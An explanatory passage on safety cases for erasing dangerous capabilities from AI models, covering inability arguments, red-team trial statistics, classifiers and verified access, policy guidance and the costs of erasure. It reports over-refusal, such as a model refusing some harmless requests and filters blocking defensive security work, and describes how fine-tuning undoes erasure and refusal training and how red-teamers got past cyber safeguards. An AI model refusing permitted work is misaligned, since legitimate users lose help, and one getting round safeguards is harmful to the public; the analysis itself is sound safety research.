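Goemans and colleagues offer a template for such an argument in computer security. The developer starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and identifies the easiest ways it could do harm. One is helping someone with technical training but no security expertise attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a security apprentice could. The developer then chooses tasks, such as hacking puzzles, to stand in for the real attack, and shows that the model doesn't raise the user to the apprentice's level on them. Each step rests on an assumption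 that could fail, for instance that the puzzles are representative of real attacks. Goemans and colleagues call these possible failures "defeaters" and list them in the template.

*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out stricter conditions. The model must fail the proxy tasks even after developers fine-tune it to do them, and must keep failing as people modify it later. The team looking for dangerous uses must be about as good at finding them as real users would be.

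Erased models have trouble meeting the fine-tuning condition, since enough training on the right text has defeated every erasure method so far. A developer could still make a narrower claim, for example that nobody with less than a certain amount of data and computing power can restore the capability. That is a claim about c₁, which turns the inability argument into an argument about cost. The developer then has to show that the attackers it worries about have less than that amount, and that nobody with enough to restore the capability will share a restored copy.

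A low score on a knowledge test is not enough evidence even for the narrower claim. The model may still contain the knowledge, and the model or its user may look it up, work it out or find another method. To rule out these possibilities, testers would have to give the edited model search tools, relevant papers and further training together, and then have capable people try to complete whole tasks with it. A high score on WMDP or a similar test is enough to show that an erasure method has failed.

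Even a well-designed test leaves some doubt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A trial in which 20 people all fail is compatible with a true success rate of 14%, because at that rate all 20 would still fail about 5% of the time. By the same reasoning, 100 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%, which is still a lot if many people try. These limits apply only to attempts like those in the trial, and later attackers may have better methods. Goemans and colleagues note that the safety case for an open model may need more foresight because the developer can't take the model offline.

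According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss models and reported that the models did not reach its high capability thresholds. This is much stronger evidence than a knowledge test, but it covers only the models of August 2025 and the attacks that OpenAI tried.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also used an inability argument to illustrate a possible safety case for a model of that time, without claiming that it would be sufficient. Such arguments have become harder to make as models have improved. Anthropic still makes one about Opus 5 and new weapons, but for known weapons it relies on safeguards.

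### What developers disclose and what they rely on

Developers publish little about what they remove from training data. For Opus 5, Anthropic mentions "deduplication and classification" without describing what the classification removed. An outsider can't tell from this whether the company filtered out any dangerous biology.

Reflection AI removed duplicates, sensitive personal data and sexual content from Beam's training data, and says it will add filtering aimed at individual harms later. Beam answered 48.5% of questions correctly on a test of molecular biology, compared with a reference score of 33% for human experts. It therefore has plenty of dual-use knowledge, and its protection against misuse comes mainly from refusal training, which others can undo.

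Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of open-weight models and found that it generally doesn't report tamper resistance or tests of tampering. A developer may have done this work without publishing it, but then outsiders can't estimate c₁.

For Opus 5, Anthropic relies heavily on controls outside the model. In computer security, a small detector monitors the model's internal activations during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block them. Security professionals can apply to a verification programme that lifts some blocks, for example so they can search for flaws that companies pay people to report. For chemistry and biology, Anthropic also uses real-time classifiers and exempts selected users. It believes these measures make the catastrophic risk low but "still not negligible".

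The outside tests of the cyber safeguards are encouraging but small. One contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent about 100 hours trying to get past them and completed one test task, using prompts that Anthropic doesn't expect to work on other tasks. Another, 10a Labs, spent about 16 hours and completed none. An automated attacker with 150 attempts per task also failed. For most of these tasks, getting past the safeguards takes more work than the testers put in, but a criminal group could spend far more than 100 hours.

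Classifiers and verified access let a company treat users differently, while erasure removes the capability for everyone. If the company can tell a hospital's security team from a burglar, it can give them different answers to the same question. But erasure still works when a classifier misses a request, so a closed developer has a reason to use both kinds of safeguard. The developer of an open-weight model has to rely much more on erasure, which is also easier to undo when the weights are public.

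Some developers delay the release of weights instead. Tse and colleagues give the example of GLM-5.3, a model from Z.AI, the Chinese company that wrote the framework with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test the model, then opened access through an interface, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The delay gives defenders time to repair the flaws the model can find, though it doesn't change what an attacker can do once the weights are out.

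### What the official guidance recommends

The European Union's guidance is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which companies can choose to sign. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, says the code's examples of measures that may be appropriate include filtering and cleaning training data, changing the model's behaviour and releasing it in stages. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks before they put it on the market. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that they must use safety margins when judging whether the risks are acceptable.

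A safety margin suits erasure well because published estimates of c₁ tend to fall as attackers improve. Tse and colleagues explain that someone who substantially changes a model's capabilities can also become its "provider" under the code. This may influence a company that adapts an open-weight model, but it would have little influence on a person who restores erased knowledge anonymously.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes no policy recommendations, but it describes filtering training data as promising, especially for open-weight models. Filtering is also costly and prone to errors, because whether a text is harmful depends on context and language. Unlearning can make a model "substantially safer", according to the report, but developers have found it hard to do robustly. The report rates filters on a model's inputs and outputs as very effective against misuse, although attackers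 can get past some of them. It generally advises combining several layers of safeguards, since each sometimes fails.

Tse and colleagues go further for open-weight models. They argue that developers should set a lower threshold for dangerous capabilities than for closed models, and should measure what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights by fine-tuning. Under their approach, testing the released model's knowledge would not be enough either.

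### What erasure costs everyone else

Erasing a capability also makes a model less useful to people who mean no harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a million legitimate users each lose $10 worth of help and that erasure stops 200 attackers. The loss is $10 million, or $50,000 for each attacker stopped. Erasure is worth that loss if each attacker had even a one in 100,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage, since the expected damage is then $100,000 per attacker. It would not be worth it if they would only have committed petty fraud.

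If a restored copy spreads, attackers download it and the safeguard no longer has any benefit. Its drawbacks remain for schools and hospitals, which go on using the official copy with the gaps in it.

In medicine, the virology papers that might help someone misuse a virus also help doctors and vaccine researchers. A filtered model can still use a paper that a user supplies, so a researcher with a good library loses less. A clinic that runs an open-weight model because it lacks reliable internet doesn't get this benefit. Barez and colleagues warned that security teams would lose help too.

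Erasure can also make a model worse at recognising danger. If a model has lost the information about which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, it can't warn someone who is about to mix them. A synthetic DNA company that uses a model to screen orders needs one that can recognise dangerous sequences. The developer of a closed model can screen requests with a separate model that retains the erased knowledge, but an open-weight model often runs without one.

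Barez and colleagues warn that a model made to unlearn one way of making a harmful substance might suggest a different one, perhaps without recognising that the result is harmful. They also warn that unlearning can make a model less robust, and that the damage to performance can grow when developers combine several safety techniques. These warnings come from a review, which doesn't show how often such problems occur.

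The alternatives have drawbacks too. In Reflection AI's own tests, Beam refused or deflected 88.9% of harmful requests but answered only 81.5% of harmless ones. Anthropic's filters on Fable 5 blocked so much defensive security work that the company loosened them for Opus 5. But filters are easier to correct than erasure, because a company can change a filter in an afternoon, while restoring removed knowledge means training the model again.

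Developers might avoid part of the loss by storing dangerous knowledge in a separate module of the model. Tse and colleagues mention early work that trains selected capabilities into such modules. A company could then offer the complete model to verified biologists through an interface and publish the weights without the module. Researchers have so far shown this method only at small scale, and it would not prevent the rest of the model from reconstructing what the module contained.
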